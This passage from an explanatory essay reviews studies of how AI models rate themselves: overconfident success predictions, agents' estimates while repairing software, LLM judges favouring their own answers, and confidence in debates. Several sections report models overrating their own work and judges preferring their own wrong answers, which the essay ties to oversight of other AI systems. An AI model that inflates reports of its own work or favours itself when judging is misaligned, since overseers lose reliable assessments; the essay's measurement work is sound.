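All the models still predicted success rates above 50% at the ninth contract. GPT-4.1's predictions hardly changed, it kept accepting contracts at about the same rate, and its profits stayed near zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 lowered its predictions somewhat and was accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, so its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned much more as they went on. More capable models generally learned better, but Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

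Barkan and colleagues conclude that some models, particularly Claude models, substantially reduced their overconfidence. However, Sonnet 3.5's estimates changed fairly little, even though its decisions changed a lot. It also got no better at telling solvable tasks from unsolvable ones. Suppose a model is offered 100 contracts and can solve 50 of them. If it accepts them all, it earns $50 and loses $50. If it accepts only the 50 it is most confident about, and can solve 30 of those, it earns $30 and loses $20, making $10 just by acting on differences in confidence that it already had.

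A prediction above 50% at the end can still be rational, because a few contracts are a short record. Suppose a model initially expects to solve 90% of tasks and gives that estimate the same weight as eight results. After four successes and four failures, its estimate should be (8 × 90% + 4 × 100%) / 16, or 70%. A model that declines contracts has even less evidence, since it gets no results from them. This explanation fits GPT-4.1 less well, because it accepted most contracts and still barely changed its predictions.

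The contracts also help address whether people or models believe the ratings they give, a question the essay-grading experiments left open. The models' decisions were consistent with their stated chances of success, assuming the models were risk-averse. Barkan and colleagues take this as a sign that the stated chances are sincere. However, each model wrote its estimate just before its decision, on the same line, so it may have chosen the decision to match the estimate.

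### Estimates during the work

In the third experiment, ten OpenAI and Claude models tried to repair faults in real software, with up to 70 actions per task. After each action, such as running a command, the model estimated its chance of eventually succeeding. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, although Barkan and colleagues had expected the estimates to improve as the models learned more about each task. Only GPT-4o, the weakest of the ten, became much less overconfident. Models that reasoned step by step made no better estimates than the others.

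The Sonnet models quickly became confident on tasks they went on to solve. Their confidence also rose on tasks they went on to fail, but more slowly. They evidently learned something from tool output early on, but later they may have taken any progress as a good sign.

Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, studied newer models on 100 harder software repairs. They used a fresh copy of each model to make the estimates, so the copy was judging work that it hadn't done itself. It could read files but couldn't run the tests. The average estimates were:

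| | GPT-5.2 Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual success rate | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Before the work | 70% | 99% | 64% |
| A quarter of the way through | 67% | 87% | 58% |
| Halfway | 63% | 80% | 37% |
| Three-quarters of the way through | 47% | 67% | 17% |
| Reviewing the finished work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| Reviewing it with instructions to find bugs | 61% | 62% | 47% |

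Here the estimates fell during the work, and Claude's ended up below its true success rate. The drop was mostly uninformative, because estimates fell by similar amounts whether the work succeeded or failed. Claude's fell slightly more on successes (46 points) than on failures (38 points). Estimates may have fallen in both cases because unfinished code looks unpromising, whether or not the agent is about to fix it.

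The Sonnet models that Barkan and colleagues tested grew more confident as they worked, whereas these copies grew less confident as they watched. Models may be more committed to work they are doing than to work they are watching. But the two studies also used different models, tasks and instructions, so comparing them can't show whether this explains the difference.

### Reviewing the finished work

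The copies became much more confident after they saw a finished repair. Gemini overestimated finished work the most, with an average estimate of 77%, which was 55 points above its success rate. Its first estimate of 99% was even further off.

Seeing the repair didn't help the copies tell successes from failures. One measure of this is the chance that a randomly chosen success received a higher estimate than a randomly chosen failure, where guessing would score 0.5. Claude's score fell from 0.64 before the work to 0.55 after it, GPT's from 0.62 to 0.58, and Gemini's from 0.53 to 0.51. With only 100 tasks, these drops could be due to chance, but the extra information should have raised the scores. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair makes the reviewing model more confident and draws its attention away from how hard the task is.

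Asking the reviewer to look for bugs reduced overestimation by 13 to 15 points. In one case, a reviewer doing an ordinary review gave a one-line repair an 85% chance of working, but the repair failed. A reviewer asked to look for bugs noticed that another part of the program would discard the result, and gave the same repair a 25% chance.

For GPT, though, the instruction mostly lowered the reviewer's estimates whether or not the repair had succeeded. They fell by 11 points on successful repairs and 12 points on failed ones, so the bias shrank but the estimates were no better at distinguishing failures from successes. Claude's estimates fell by 8 and 16 points, and Gemini's by 5 and 18. A larger drop on failed repairs is what we would want, but neither difference was statistically significant.

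On 25 tasks, both reviewers rated GPT's repairs above Gemini's, so they weren't simply favouring their own model's work. GPT gave its own repairs an average of 74% and Gemini's 51%, while Gemini gave its own 72% and GPT's 91%. GPT's repairs were better, so Gemini ranked the two correctly, but both of its averages were far too high.

More recent models do not all overestimate themselves. In *AgentTime*, a preliminary study, Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026) gave models a working program and asked them to write their own version from scratch. The models could run the original but couldn't see the tests that would determine their score. Afterwards, each model rated its work from 0 to 100. Claude Opus 4.8 passed about 65% of the tests and GPT-5.5 about 61%, and both overrated their scores by about 20 points on average. GPT-5.6 Sol also consistently overrated its work, sometimes giving a rating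 in the mid-90s to work that scored below 50. Claude Opus 5 usually underrated its work, typically by more than 10 points.

Opus 5 underestimated high scores and overestimated low ones, as Moore and Healy's model predicts people will. It estimated 86% for two programs that scored 99.5% and 96.7%, but on one very hard program, it and Sol both estimated around 70% when the real scores were 7% and 14.5%. These results don't yet show that Opus 5 is modest, because its average score of 96.8% left only about three points of room to overestimate.

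The models' time estimates also don't fit a general bias toward flattering self-assessment, which would presumably produce short estimates. GPT-5.5 predicted that the programs would take it 72 minutes on average, but it finished in 17.5. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko also asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol how long "a frontier AI agent" would take, which comes closer to asking how they rank. Both predicted slightly shorter times for themselves, but this is overplacement only if they were wrong.

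### People and chatbots on the same tasks

Few studies put people and models through the same test. Cash, Oppenheimer and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying uncert-AI-nty*, did so with older chatbots. In three of their studies, people and chatbots predicted how many questions they would get right, answered them, and then estimated how many they had got right. The first study used 20 rough sketches that they had to identify, the second 22 trivia questions and the third 30 questions about life at an unnamed university. The trivia and university questions had two possible answers each. The averages were:

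| Task | Who answered | Predicted beforehand | Actual score | Estimated afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sketches (20) | People | 13.10 | 12.38 | 12.87 |
| | ChatGPT-4 | 13.23 | 12.50 | 16.07 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 10.03 | 0.93 | 14.40 |
| Trivia (22) | People | 11.15 | 11.52 | 9.69 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 17.14 | 13.81 | 17.21 |
| | Gemini 1.5 Flash | 14.76 | 9.82 | 16.47 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 14.11 | 16.16 | 15.06 |
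| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 14.76 | 13.16 | 13.69 |
| University (30) | People | 17.96 | 15.45 | 16.72 |
| | ChatGPT-4o | 22.69 | 16.30 | 22.92 |
| | Gemini 2.0 Flash | 17.75 | 16.68 | 20.24 |
| | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 18.94 | 19.28 | 20.26 |
| | Claude Haiku 3.5 | 18.04 | 14.10 | 17.48 |

Gemini identified fewer than one sketch in twenty, yet afterwards it raised its estimate of its score from about 10 to about 14. ChatGPT identified sketches as well as people did and predicted a similar score, but afterwards it overestimated its score by 3.6 sketches, while people overestimated theirs by only 0.5.

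After the tasks, people's estimates of their own scores improved clearly for the sketches and marginally for the university questions. On the trivia questions they became too pessimistic, estimating fewer correct answers than the 11 they could have expected from guessing. Claude Haiku's estimates became more accurate in both studies that tested it, and Claude Sonnet's did in the first of its two. These results are more mixed than Carnegie Mellon University's account of the research, Bittel's *AI Chatbots Remain Overconfident*, which reports that only the people seemed able to adjust their expectations afterwards.

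Nobody saw their results in the main rounds, either. The chatbots' later estimates show whether they could judge their work from having done it, but not whether they would lower those estimates after learning they had done badly. The practice rounds provide more evidence about the effect of feedback, because everyone learned the right answers there. Gemini saw the answers to five practice sketches before it predicted a score of 10 out of 20. If those sketches were as hard for it as the rest, it probably got all five wrong.

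Standardised effect sizes would exaggerate the gap between people's and ChatGPT's overestimates. On the university questions, people overestimated their scores by 2.5 questions and ChatGPT by 6.4, about two and a half times as much. The effect sizes for these predictions were 0.45 for people and 3.28 for ChatGPT, about seven times as large. ChatGPT's effect size is so large partly because the researchers ran the same model 100 times, and its answers varied much less than those of 110 different people.

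### How much checking and feedback help

The models overestimated themselves on most of these tasks, even though all of the tasks were checkable. Checkability alone therefore doesn't make self-ratings accurate. It might make them less inflated, but none of these experiments tested this by comparing checkable tasks with uncheckable ones of similar difficulty, or by warning only half of the models that someone would check their predictions.

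Feedback in context helped some models but not others. *Metacognition in LLMs* (2026), a survey of research on how models judge their own thinking, cites evidence that models struggle to adjust their confidence to their past performance, a limitation it says people don't have. This gives people too much credit, since tournament chess players also overrate themselves. However, those players knew their official ratings, while Gemini misjudged how well it had done on a round of sketches it had just finished.

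Training may improve a model's self-estimates more than showing it a few results in context. *Metacognition and Uncertainty Communication in Humans and Large Language Models* (2025) reports that training can improve confidence judgments in both people and models. But training that only improves a model's performance can reduce overestimation without lowering its predictions. For example, Tmax-9B, a version of Qwen3.5-9B trained further on terminal tasks, overestimated its success on the easier set by 16 points less than Qwen3.5-9B did. About 13 of those points came from solving more tasks and only about 3 from lower predictions.

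Developers can also grade the estimate itself. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (2026) uses the Brier score, a penalty equal to the squared difference between the estimated chance of success and the result, where success counts as 1 and failure as 0. An agent that succeeds 20% of the time would average a penalty of 0.20 × 0.01 + 0.80 × 0.81, or 0.65, if it always estimated 90%. If it always estimated 20%, its average penalty would be 0.16, the lowest possible for a constant estimate.

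Before this training, agents built on two Qwen models judged their own chances of success poorly. The smaller one completed about 20% of its simulated household tasks, but in one check it estimated its chance of success at exactly 50% at the start of every task. Both agents' estimates scored 0.65 at separating successful from failed attempts at the same task, where 0.5 is guessing. A rule that only counted the steps taken in an attempt scored 0.75 for one agent and 0.68 for the other.

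## How AI judges rate their own answers against those of other models

Developers often use one language model to grade the answers of others, because paying people to do it is slow and expensive. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges*, Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026) paid $77.81 to have two models score 2,000 answers, and estimated that human graders would have cost between $5,000 and $7,500. Developers use these grades to rank models and train new ones, and a judge sometimes grades its own answers alongside those of other models.

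A typical judge reads a question and two answers, labeled A and B with no authors named, and replies with the letter of the answer it rates better. Many judges favor the answer in a particular position, so researchers usually ask twice, swapping the order the second time. They then count the verdicts or use the probability that the judge gives to each letter.

Self-preference is a bias only when quality doesn't justify it. A model that writes better answers than its rivals should usually pick its own, just as a driver who is above average is right to say so. Self-preference bias is the excess probability that a judge will favour its own answer over an equally good one. A judge that picks its own answer when the other is better has overplaced itself on that question.

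### Votes the judge did not earn

Suppose a judge compares its own answers with a rival's on 100 questions. Its own answer is better on 60 of them, but it picks itself on 70. The simplest measure of bias is the difference, 10 percentage points. The votes behind that figure might look like this:

| | Picks itself | Picks the rival | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Its own answer is better | 56 | 4 | 60 |
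| The rival's answer is better | 14 | 26 | 40 |
| Total | 70 | 30 | 100 |

The judge wrongly votes for its own answers 14 times and wrongly votes against them 4 times, for a net gain of 10 votes. A judge that made these errors 30 and 20 times would have the same net gain, although it would be much worse at judging.

Many researchers therefore look only at the questions where the judge's answer was worse. This judge picks its own answer on 14 of those 40, or 35%. But some of those votes may not reflect favouritism, because a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will pick some bad ones whoever wrote them. Suppose we replace its 40 worse answers with equally bad ones from another model, and it picks 12 of those, or 30%. The excess is then 5 percentage points, or 2 of the 14 votes.

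### Tasks with known answers

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, used questions that a computer can mark: 500 maths problems, 1,000 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, and some short programming tasks. Each of eleven judges from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families compared its answers with those of the same seven rival models, and could declare a tie.

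Models that did better on a task also picked their own answers more often, with correlations of 0.77 to 0.82. Most of this preference was justified, because the better models were also more accurate judges. The next table compares the largest Qwen judge with the smallest Llama judge on questions where either the judge or its rival was right, but not both.

| Judge | Task | Votes for itself that were correct | How often it picked itself when only the rival was right |
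|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | Maths | 97.3% | 86.2% |
| | Knowledge | 84.1% | 73.5% |
| | Code | 85.1% | 62.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Maths | 51.8% | 32.7% |
| | Knowledge | 33.3% | 30.1% |
| | Code | 53.4% | 44.4% |

Qwen2.5-72B seldom got a maths problem wrong, so nearly all its votes for its own answers were correct. When it did get one wrong, it usually preferred its own answer to the right one. The researchers see this as a safety problem, since a strong model that is confident in its mistakes could reject better answers from the systems it oversees.

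The 86.2% is based on very few mistakes. It is also an equally weighted average across rivals, and the rate was 100% against five of them but only about 50% against the other two. A rerun of the experiment had only 20 examples for this judge on the maths problems.

A high rate on these questions doesn't have to come from a model's bias toward its own answers, either. If a model has wrongly learned that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it will answer "Sydney" and then reject "Canberra", whoever wrote the two answers. Strong models get easy questions right, so a larger share of their mistakes may come from firmly learned falsehoods like this one.

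### Other models' wrong answers

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tried to separate favouritism from bad judging. They took questions on which the judge's answer was worse than a rival's, found answers by other models that were also worse than the rival's, and had the judge compare those with the same rival answer. The judge had written neither answer in these comparisons, so it couldn't favour its own.

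The judges voted for other models' bad answers almost as often as for their own. Over 37,448 comparisons, only about 10.4% of the apparent bias remained. 44% of the experiments showed no bias or a reversed one, and half of the results were no longer statistically significant.

The 10.4% figure depends on how apparent bias is defined. Roytburg and colleagues defined it as the full probability that a judge votes for its own answer when that answer is worse. A judge that chose at random would therefore show 50% apparent bias, and the control would correctly remove all of it. The percentage points that remain after the control are more informative than the percentage removed, and they vary a lot between judges.

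On the knowledge questions, the excess for Qwen judges grew with their size, from 3 points for the smallest to 10, 13, 17 and then 19 for the largest. Llama-3.3-70B had an excess of 23 points, while the small Llama-3.2-3B was 13 points less likely to vote for its own wrong answers than for other models' wrong answers. So there is still reason to worry about strong judges after applying the control, but less than before.

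The control can also reveal bias in a judge whose raw rate is low. On the programming tasks, Qwen2.5-72B voted for its own faulty programs 25.8% of the time, one of the lowest rates among the eleven judges. But it voted for other models' faulty programs only 15.5% of the time, so its excess was the largest of the eleven.

The replacement answers could be wrong in a different way from the judge's own, so a shared false belief might still explain the excess. Roytburg and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only replacements with the same wrong final answer. Averaged over maths, knowledge and code, the excess was still 13 points for Llama-3.3-70B, 12 for Qwen2.5-32B and 8 for Qwen2.5-72B, but zero or below for the other eight judges. A false belief about the answer can't explain why the first three judges preferred their own version of the same mistake, but the way they had written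 or argued for it might.

The control also casts doubt on a proposed remedy, which is to have judges write out their reasoning before the verdict. Chen, Wei and colleagues found that judges picked their own wrong answers less often when they did this. For Qwen2.5-7B, the rate on maths problems fell from 57% to 19%. That could happen because reasoning helps a judge reject any model's wrong answer. When Roytburg and colleagues applied their control, the results were inconsistent. With reasoning, Llama-3.3-70B's excess on knowledge questions fell from 23 points to 10, but Qwen2.5-14B's excess on maths rose from about −3 points to 18.

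### Tasks without an answer key

For open-ended tasks, such as giving advice, researchers need another way to decide which answer is better. *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the majority verdict of three outside models. It measures bias as the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer, minus the share in which the panel picks the judge's answer.

Whether a model appears to favor its own answers can depend on whether its choices are compared with the other model's or with a panel's. When Qwen2.5-72B compared its answers with those of Llama-3.1-70B, it preferred its own 52.3% of the time. Llama preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time, so Qwen looks slightly biased toward itself by that comparison. But the panel preferred Qwen's answers 54.5% of the time, so by the panel's standard Qwen slightly underrated them.

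The panel's judgments aren't definitive. On 100 items that people also judged, the panel agreed with them 74% of the time. The overall win rates were closer (66% from the panel and 63% from people) because some of the disagreements cancelled out.

By this measure, small judges were much more biased than large ones. Qwen2.5-0.5B had a bias of 41.7 points and Qwen2.5-14B had a bias of 2.1, both against Llama-3.1-70B. This seems to contradict the finding that larger judges favour themselves more, but guessing can explain the small judges' high scores. Suppose that, according to the panel, a weak model wins only 8% of its comparisons. If that model picks winners at random, it will pick itself 50% of the time and appear to have a bias of 42 points.

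Roytburg and colleagues reused the data from *Beyond the Surface*, and their results fit this explanation. Qwen2.5-0.5B voted for its own worse answers 49.8% of the time and for other models' worse answers 50.0% of the time, so its bias of 41.7 points was mostly, and perhaps entirely, an inability to judge. Qwen2.5-14B, which had seemed almost unbiased, voted for its own worse answers 9.2 points more often than for other models' worse answers.

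Style seems to account for some of the self-preference that remains. Chen, Wang and colleagues had another model rewrite both answers in the same style, such as a humorous one, before the judges compared them. Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2, and Qwen2.5-7B's from 8.4 to 5.9. This suggests judges partly favour a familiar way of writing. However, rewriting could also have made the answers closer in quality, leaving smaller differences for a poor judge to miss.

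### Pairs of equal quality

Yang and colleagues had 20 AI judges compare their own answers with other models' answers that were about equally good. Two outside models scored each answer to 100 open-ended questions from 0 to 10, and the researchers treated answers within 0.25 points of each other as equal. Each judge saw the paired answers in both orders, and the researchers counted a vote for itself only if it picked its own answer both times. For comparison, they measured how often the judge picked a given answer both times when other models had written both answers.

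| Judge | Picked its own answer both times | Picked another model's answer both times | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongCat-Flash-Chat | 74.1% | 43.4% | +30.7 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 56.6% | 34.1% | +22.6 |
| Grok-4-Fast | 37.3% | 33.7% | +3.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 11.9% | 27.1% | −15.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 19.3% | 42.2% | −22.9 |

(Differences are in percentage points and can be off by 0.1 because of rounding.)

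Eight of the 20 judges favoured themselves, nine favoured others, and three were close to neutral. The average difference across all 20 was under 2 points, so individual judges can be strongly biased without the group showing anything like the better-than-average effect.

These pairs may not have been as equal as the method requires. The two scoring models differed by an average of 0.54 points on the same answer, more than twice the gap that counted as a tie. When people grouped a set of deliberately difficult answers by quality, they agreed with the method about 80% of the time.

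The comparison rate, as Yang and colleagues define it, covers every pair of other models' answers in both directions, so it can never exceed 50% and mainly measures how consistent the judge is. It doesn't show whether judges in general like LongCat's answers. If other judges also preferred them to supposedly equal ones, LongCat's preference for its own answers would reflect taste or real quality, and Claude's apparent modesty might have a similar explanation. Having the other 19 judges compare the same pairs would settle this.

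Yang and colleagues also had judges pick the better answer separately on relevance, accuracy, depth, logic and clarity, with the answer that won on most of these winning overall. This reduced the bias by 31.5% on average among strongly biased judges. People can define good driving to suit themselves by choosing which skills count. The fixed list keeps the judge from making a similar choice, although the judge can still decide what counts as "depth".

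### Whether an answer key makes a difference

If checkability restrains self-enhancement, judges should favour themselves more where no answer key could prove them wrong. We can't test this by setting the 86% for maths beside the 2.1 points for open-ended questions, because the two studies measured different things. Roytburg and colleagues used the same control on both sorts of task, and three small judges took part in most of them. Their excess votes for their own worse answers, in percentage points, were:

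| Task | What decided which answer was better | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | Answer key | 9.4 | −4.7 | −1.6 | 1.0 |
| Knowledge | Answer key | 10.3 | 0.3 | −5.9 | 1.6 |
| Code | Running the program | 6.6 | 1.0 | 0.0 | 2.5 |
| Translation | Panel of models | 3.1 | 3.1 | 8.1 | 4.8 |
| Truthfulness | Panel of models | 11.7 | 9.1 | 12.3 | 11.0 |
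| Following instructions | Panel of models | 4.9 | 6.8 | 22.9 | 11.5 |

The averages are all higher where there was no answer key, as the checkability account predicts. But much of the difference comes from Gemma, and Qwen shows no clear pattern. Three Qwen judges of other sizes also took part in the instruction task. If we add them and leave out Gemma, the average excess is 6.1 points for following instructions and 4.7 for the three tasks with definite answers, a difference of only 1.4 points.

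The pattern reversed for news summaries, which also have no answer key. GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were 18 to 23 points less likely to vote for a worse summary when it was their own than when it was another model's. Neither judge took part in the other tasks, so it is unclear whether the reversal comes from the judges or from the summaries.

The matching is also less exact without an answer key. Two wrong answers to a multiple-choice question are about equally wrong, but one piece of advice may lose narrowly to a rival's while another loses badly. If the judge's own answers tended to lose more narrowly than the replacements, voting for them more often would be reasonable. The panel's mistakes add uncertainty.

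Yang and colleagues compared only tasks without answer keys, so their results don't bear on this question. They report stronger average bias on explanations than on creative writing among the judges that favoured themselves, but their figures conflict. For example, they give Gemma-3-27B's bias on creative writing as −0.12 in one place and +0.117 in another.

The evidence that judges favour themselves more without an answer key is therefore weak. It is also a poor test of whether fear of exposure affects their ratings, since the researchers held the answer keys and the instructions didn't warn the judges that anyone would check their verdicts.

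### Blind judging and author labels

Judges in these experiments saw unsigned answers but might have recognised their own style. Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, avoided this problem by having models judge choices instead of writing. Ten models, including Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, each made 30 selections of 20 story ideas from a fixed list of 200. The same models then rated all 300 selections from 1 to 7 on four qualities, including originality and coherence.

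The ideas were already written, so no model could favour its own phrasing. The models' selections still differed enough that a simple program could identify which model had made a given selection 51% of the time, compared with 10% by guessing.

Seven of the ten judges gave their own selections a higher average score than other models' when the selections were unsigned. The gap was largest for Kimi K2.6, at 1.09 points, but nearly all the other judges rated Kimi's selections highly too. Grok 4.3 rated its own selections 0.67 points lower than other models', and the smaller of two Qwen models rated its own 0.90 points lower.

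After adjusting for how harsh each judge was and how good each model's selections were, Chae and colleagues found an average self-preference of 0.18 points. It disappeared when they excluded Llama 4 Maverick and Mistral Large 3, whose ratings were one of two neighbouring scores at least 81% of the time.

A judge that barely distinguishes between selections can appear to favor its own in this sort of analysis. Suppose it gives every model's selections a 6, including its own, while other judges rate its selections below average. Its predicted self-rating is then below 6, so the 6 looks like self-enhancement even though the judge rated every model the same.

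Leaving out judges after seeing their scores could let researchers remove results they don't like, so Chae and colleagues also ran an analysis that kept all ten and allowed each its own degree of self-preference. Average self-preference was again not significantly different from zero, but it varied widely between judges. With only ten judges, the experiment can't rule out a modest average bias, and some judges may have a larger one.

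In the second experiment, the researchers added labels. For each judge, they paired selections of its own with other models' selections that it had rated about equally when they were unsigned. The judge then rated each selection twice over, once with a label calling it "your own selection" and once with a label attributing it to "another language model". Half of the labels were therefore false. The average ratings were:

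| Who made the selection | Label said the judge made it | Label said another model made it |
|---|---|---|
| The judge | 4.92 | 4.50 |
| Another model | 4.91 | 4.48 |

The label changed the rating by 0.43 points, while the real author made almost no difference. All ten judges gave higher ratings under the "own" label than under the other-model label. Compared with their ratings of unsigned work, six judges rated work higher under the "own" label and lower under the other-model label. Claude Opus 4.7 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro only raised their ratings under the "own" label, and GPT-5.5 only lowered its ratings under the other-model label. Llama 4 Maverick lowered its ratings under both labels, but less under "own".

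The difference between the effects of authorship and labels is especially clear in the smaller Qwen model's ratings. When selections were unsigned, it rated its own well below other models', but labels changed its ratings more than those of any other judge.

The lower ratings may reflect a bias against rivals or a bias against language models in general, because the label "another language model" indicates both that the work is not the judge's own and that a machine produced it. Like the generic-agent control, the label names no particular competitor. A third label, such as "a human writer", would help separate the two explanations.

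The differences between criteria do not clearly support the visibility account. The effect was larger for originality (0.53) than for coherence (0.29), which fits the account because it is easier to show that a story contradicts itself than that an idea is fresh. But the effect was also small for whether the story was worth telling (0.32), which is at least as much a matter of opinion as originality.

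Chae and colleagues repeated the label experiment with 90 research proposals, rewritten in a common style and rated on ten-point scales. The "own" label raised overall ratings by 0.20 points and novelty by 0.24, but lowered feasibility by 0.12. A general tendency to present themselves favorably wouldn't explain the lower feasibility ratings. The judges may instead have learned to associate their own proposals with bold ideas that are hard to carry out, though the experiment didn't test this.

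### Changing what a model takes itself to be

While Chae and colleagues changed the apparent author of the work, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) changed the apparent identity of the model in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*. They gave the model two names, such as GPT and Gemini, and a list of good and bad words, such as "wonderful" and "terrible", and asked it to write one of the names after each word. A model with no preference should pair its own name with good words and its rival's with bad ones about half the time.

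On its public website, GPT-4o made the self-flattering choice 90% of the time against Claude and 98% against Gemini. When the researchers used the API instead, the figures fell to 51% and 53%, about what chance would produce.

The likely reason is that the website gives the model hidden instructions that begin by telling it that it is ChatGPT. Without them, GPT-4o readily agreed that it was a version of Claude. The researchers therefore added a line telling the model who it was, which was sometimes false:

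| Model and rival | Told its true identity | Told it was the rival |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, against Gemini | 94.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o, against Claude | 91.2% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against GPT | 98.9% | 55.6% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, against Claude | 89.5% | 11.8% |

(The percentages show how often the model favoured its real name.)

The preference followed the assigned identity in three of the four cases and disappeared in the fourth. It also appeared with a made-up model called Kingo, which the models could not have read about. Mentioning a name was not enough, since telling GPT-4o "You are not ChatGPT" didn't make it favour ChatGPT in the same way.

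A model given the role of ChatGPT might praise ChatGPT only because the role seems to call for it. Lehr and colleagues tested this by also telling the models to be neutral and unbiased. Gemini's preference didn't change, which is evidence against deliberate role-playing. But a model could still play the role automatically, having learned from human writing that speakers tend to say good things about themselves. That would produce the same answers without any self-enhancement motive.

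These word tests also have no right answer. Nobody can show that "wonderful" belongs to Gemini instead of GPT, so the results are evidence of a preference but not of inflated ratings. Lehr and colleagues report that the effect extended to evaluations of job candidates and AI technologies, where a preference could do more harm.

Identity and authorship labels both change a model's evaluations without changing its abilities. Removing names from answers is therefore an easy precaution, but a judge can still favour a familiar style or miss its own mistakes.

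Names are harder to remove when the rating is about who did the work. Anthropic's September 2026 index of AI-led research, for example, relied on ratings by the company's own models. If those models knew they were rating work by a Claude model, the label could have raised their ratings, or lowered them as it did for feasibility. Anthropic could test this by asking its models to rate the same project records twice, once with the work credited to Claude and once to another company's model.

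## How AI agents rate themselves in debates, teams and delegation

When several AI agents share work, developers often use the agents' own confidence to decide which agent takes each task and whose answer the group adopts. In an auction, for example, each agent bids by stating how likely it is to do the task well, and the highest bidder gets the task. The bids are in effect relative self-ratings, even if nobody has asked the agents to compare themselves.

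An auction can still pick the agent most likely to succeed when bids are inflated, as long as the bids stay in the right order. If agent A has a 70% chance of success and agent B has a 50% chance, A still wins when both add 20 points to their bids, but B wins if it alone adds 30.

Bids also stop being useful when they all reach the top of the scale. In *The Cost of Consensus* (2026), between 78.5% and 95.6% of confidence scores were exactly 100, depending on the model. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) reports that confidence averaged 99.5 for right answers and 97.2 for wrong ones. Such small gaps can still affect the outcome. *Enhancing Multi-Agent Debate System Performance via Confidence Expression* (2025) suggests that when models disagree, the order of their confidence scores helps determine the final answer. *CRAwDAD* (2025) found that models changed their answers more often when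 their opponent was more confident, though more confident opponents may also have argued better.

*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that agents bidding for work include their past success rate on similar tasks in their bids. *Agora* (2026), an auction system, adjusts bids for overconfidence before it assigns the work.

### Playing the expert and the layman

Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, adapted Moore and Healy's quiz experiment for Llama-3-70B, Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4o. The models read sets of ten multiple-choice questions in physics, chemistry and biology and estimated how many they could answer correctly. They answered the questions in a separate prompt. Averaged over the three subjects, GPT-4o's results were:

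| Level | Estimated score | Actual score | Overestimation |
|---|---|---|---|
| High school | 92.1% | 83.1% | 9.0 points |
| College | 87.7% | 74.3% | 13.4 points |
| Expert | 60.6% | 48.2% | 12.4 points |

People tend to underestimate their scores on easy quizzes, but GPT-4o overestimated its scores at every difficulty level. Claude underestimated itself on some easy questions. In college biology, it got 89.3% right and its estimates were off by 17.1 points on average, but overestimation could account for at most 10.7 of those points. Claude's and Llama's estimates changed relatively little with difficulty.

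To study placement, the researchers asked each model how many questions someone else would get right, describing that person as an expert, a layman or a randomly chosen person. To get that person's actual score, they told the model to play the role and answer the questions itself. Playing a role barely changed the model's accuracy.

Compared with their errors about themselves, all three models expected too much of the expert and too little of the layman. Llama and GPT-4o also expected too little of the randomly chosen person, while Claude's estimate was fairly balanced. (Xu and colleagues call the first result "overplacement" of the expert, which reverses the usual meaning. A model that overrates the expert has placed itself too low.)

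These apparent errors may arise because the model answers too well when it plays a layman. Suppose a model predicts that it will get 8 questions right and that a layman will get 4. It gets 7, both as itself and when playing the layman, so its prediction for the layman looks three too low. But a real layman might get 3. Both predictions would then be one too high, and the predicted gap of four questions would be correct.

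A persona is therefore a poor comparison target, because the role changes the model's predictions but not the information available to it. The experiment shows that models' predictions reflect plausible stereotypes about experts and laymen, but not whether models overplace themselves. Xu and colleagues also don't break the persona results down by difficulty, so we can't tell whether models, like people, rank themselves too high on easy questions and too low on hard ones.

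Other models make better comparison targets because they have scores of their own. Margalit, Avram and colleagues (2026), in *Agents-as-Peers*, had twelve models answer the same 420 questions and score all the answers from 1 to 10. Most gave their own answers higher scores than the other models did, but a model that scored every answer leniently would do this without favouring itself. On a separate set of questions with known answers, models' self-scores correlated with their accuracy at 0.54, while their peers' scores correlated at 0.90. Part of that advantage comes from averaging eleven judges, but a developer choosing between agents would still do better to use peer scores.

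### Debates that both sides expect to win

In a debate between two models, each model faces a real opponent, and researchers can detect overconfidence without an answer key. Only one side can win, so the two models' chances of winning must add up to 100%. If both models put their own chance at 75%, at least one is too confident.

Prasad and Nguyen (2025), in *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, ran 60 debates between pairs drawn from ten models. Each debate had three rounds, and after writing each speech a model privately stated its chance of winning. It wrote its opening speech, and placed its first bet, before seeing its opponent's. In three further sets of 60 debates, each model debated a copy of itself and learned that its opponent was equally capable. The average bets were:

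| Debate | After opening | After rebuttal | After final speech |
|---|---|---|---|
| Against a different model | 72.9% | 77.7% | 83.3% |
| Against a copy | 64.1% | 69.1% | 75.2% |
| Against a copy, told the chance was exactly 50% | 50.0% | 55.8% | 57.1% |
| Against a copy, with bets visible to both sides | 63.5% | 69.4% | 74.2% |

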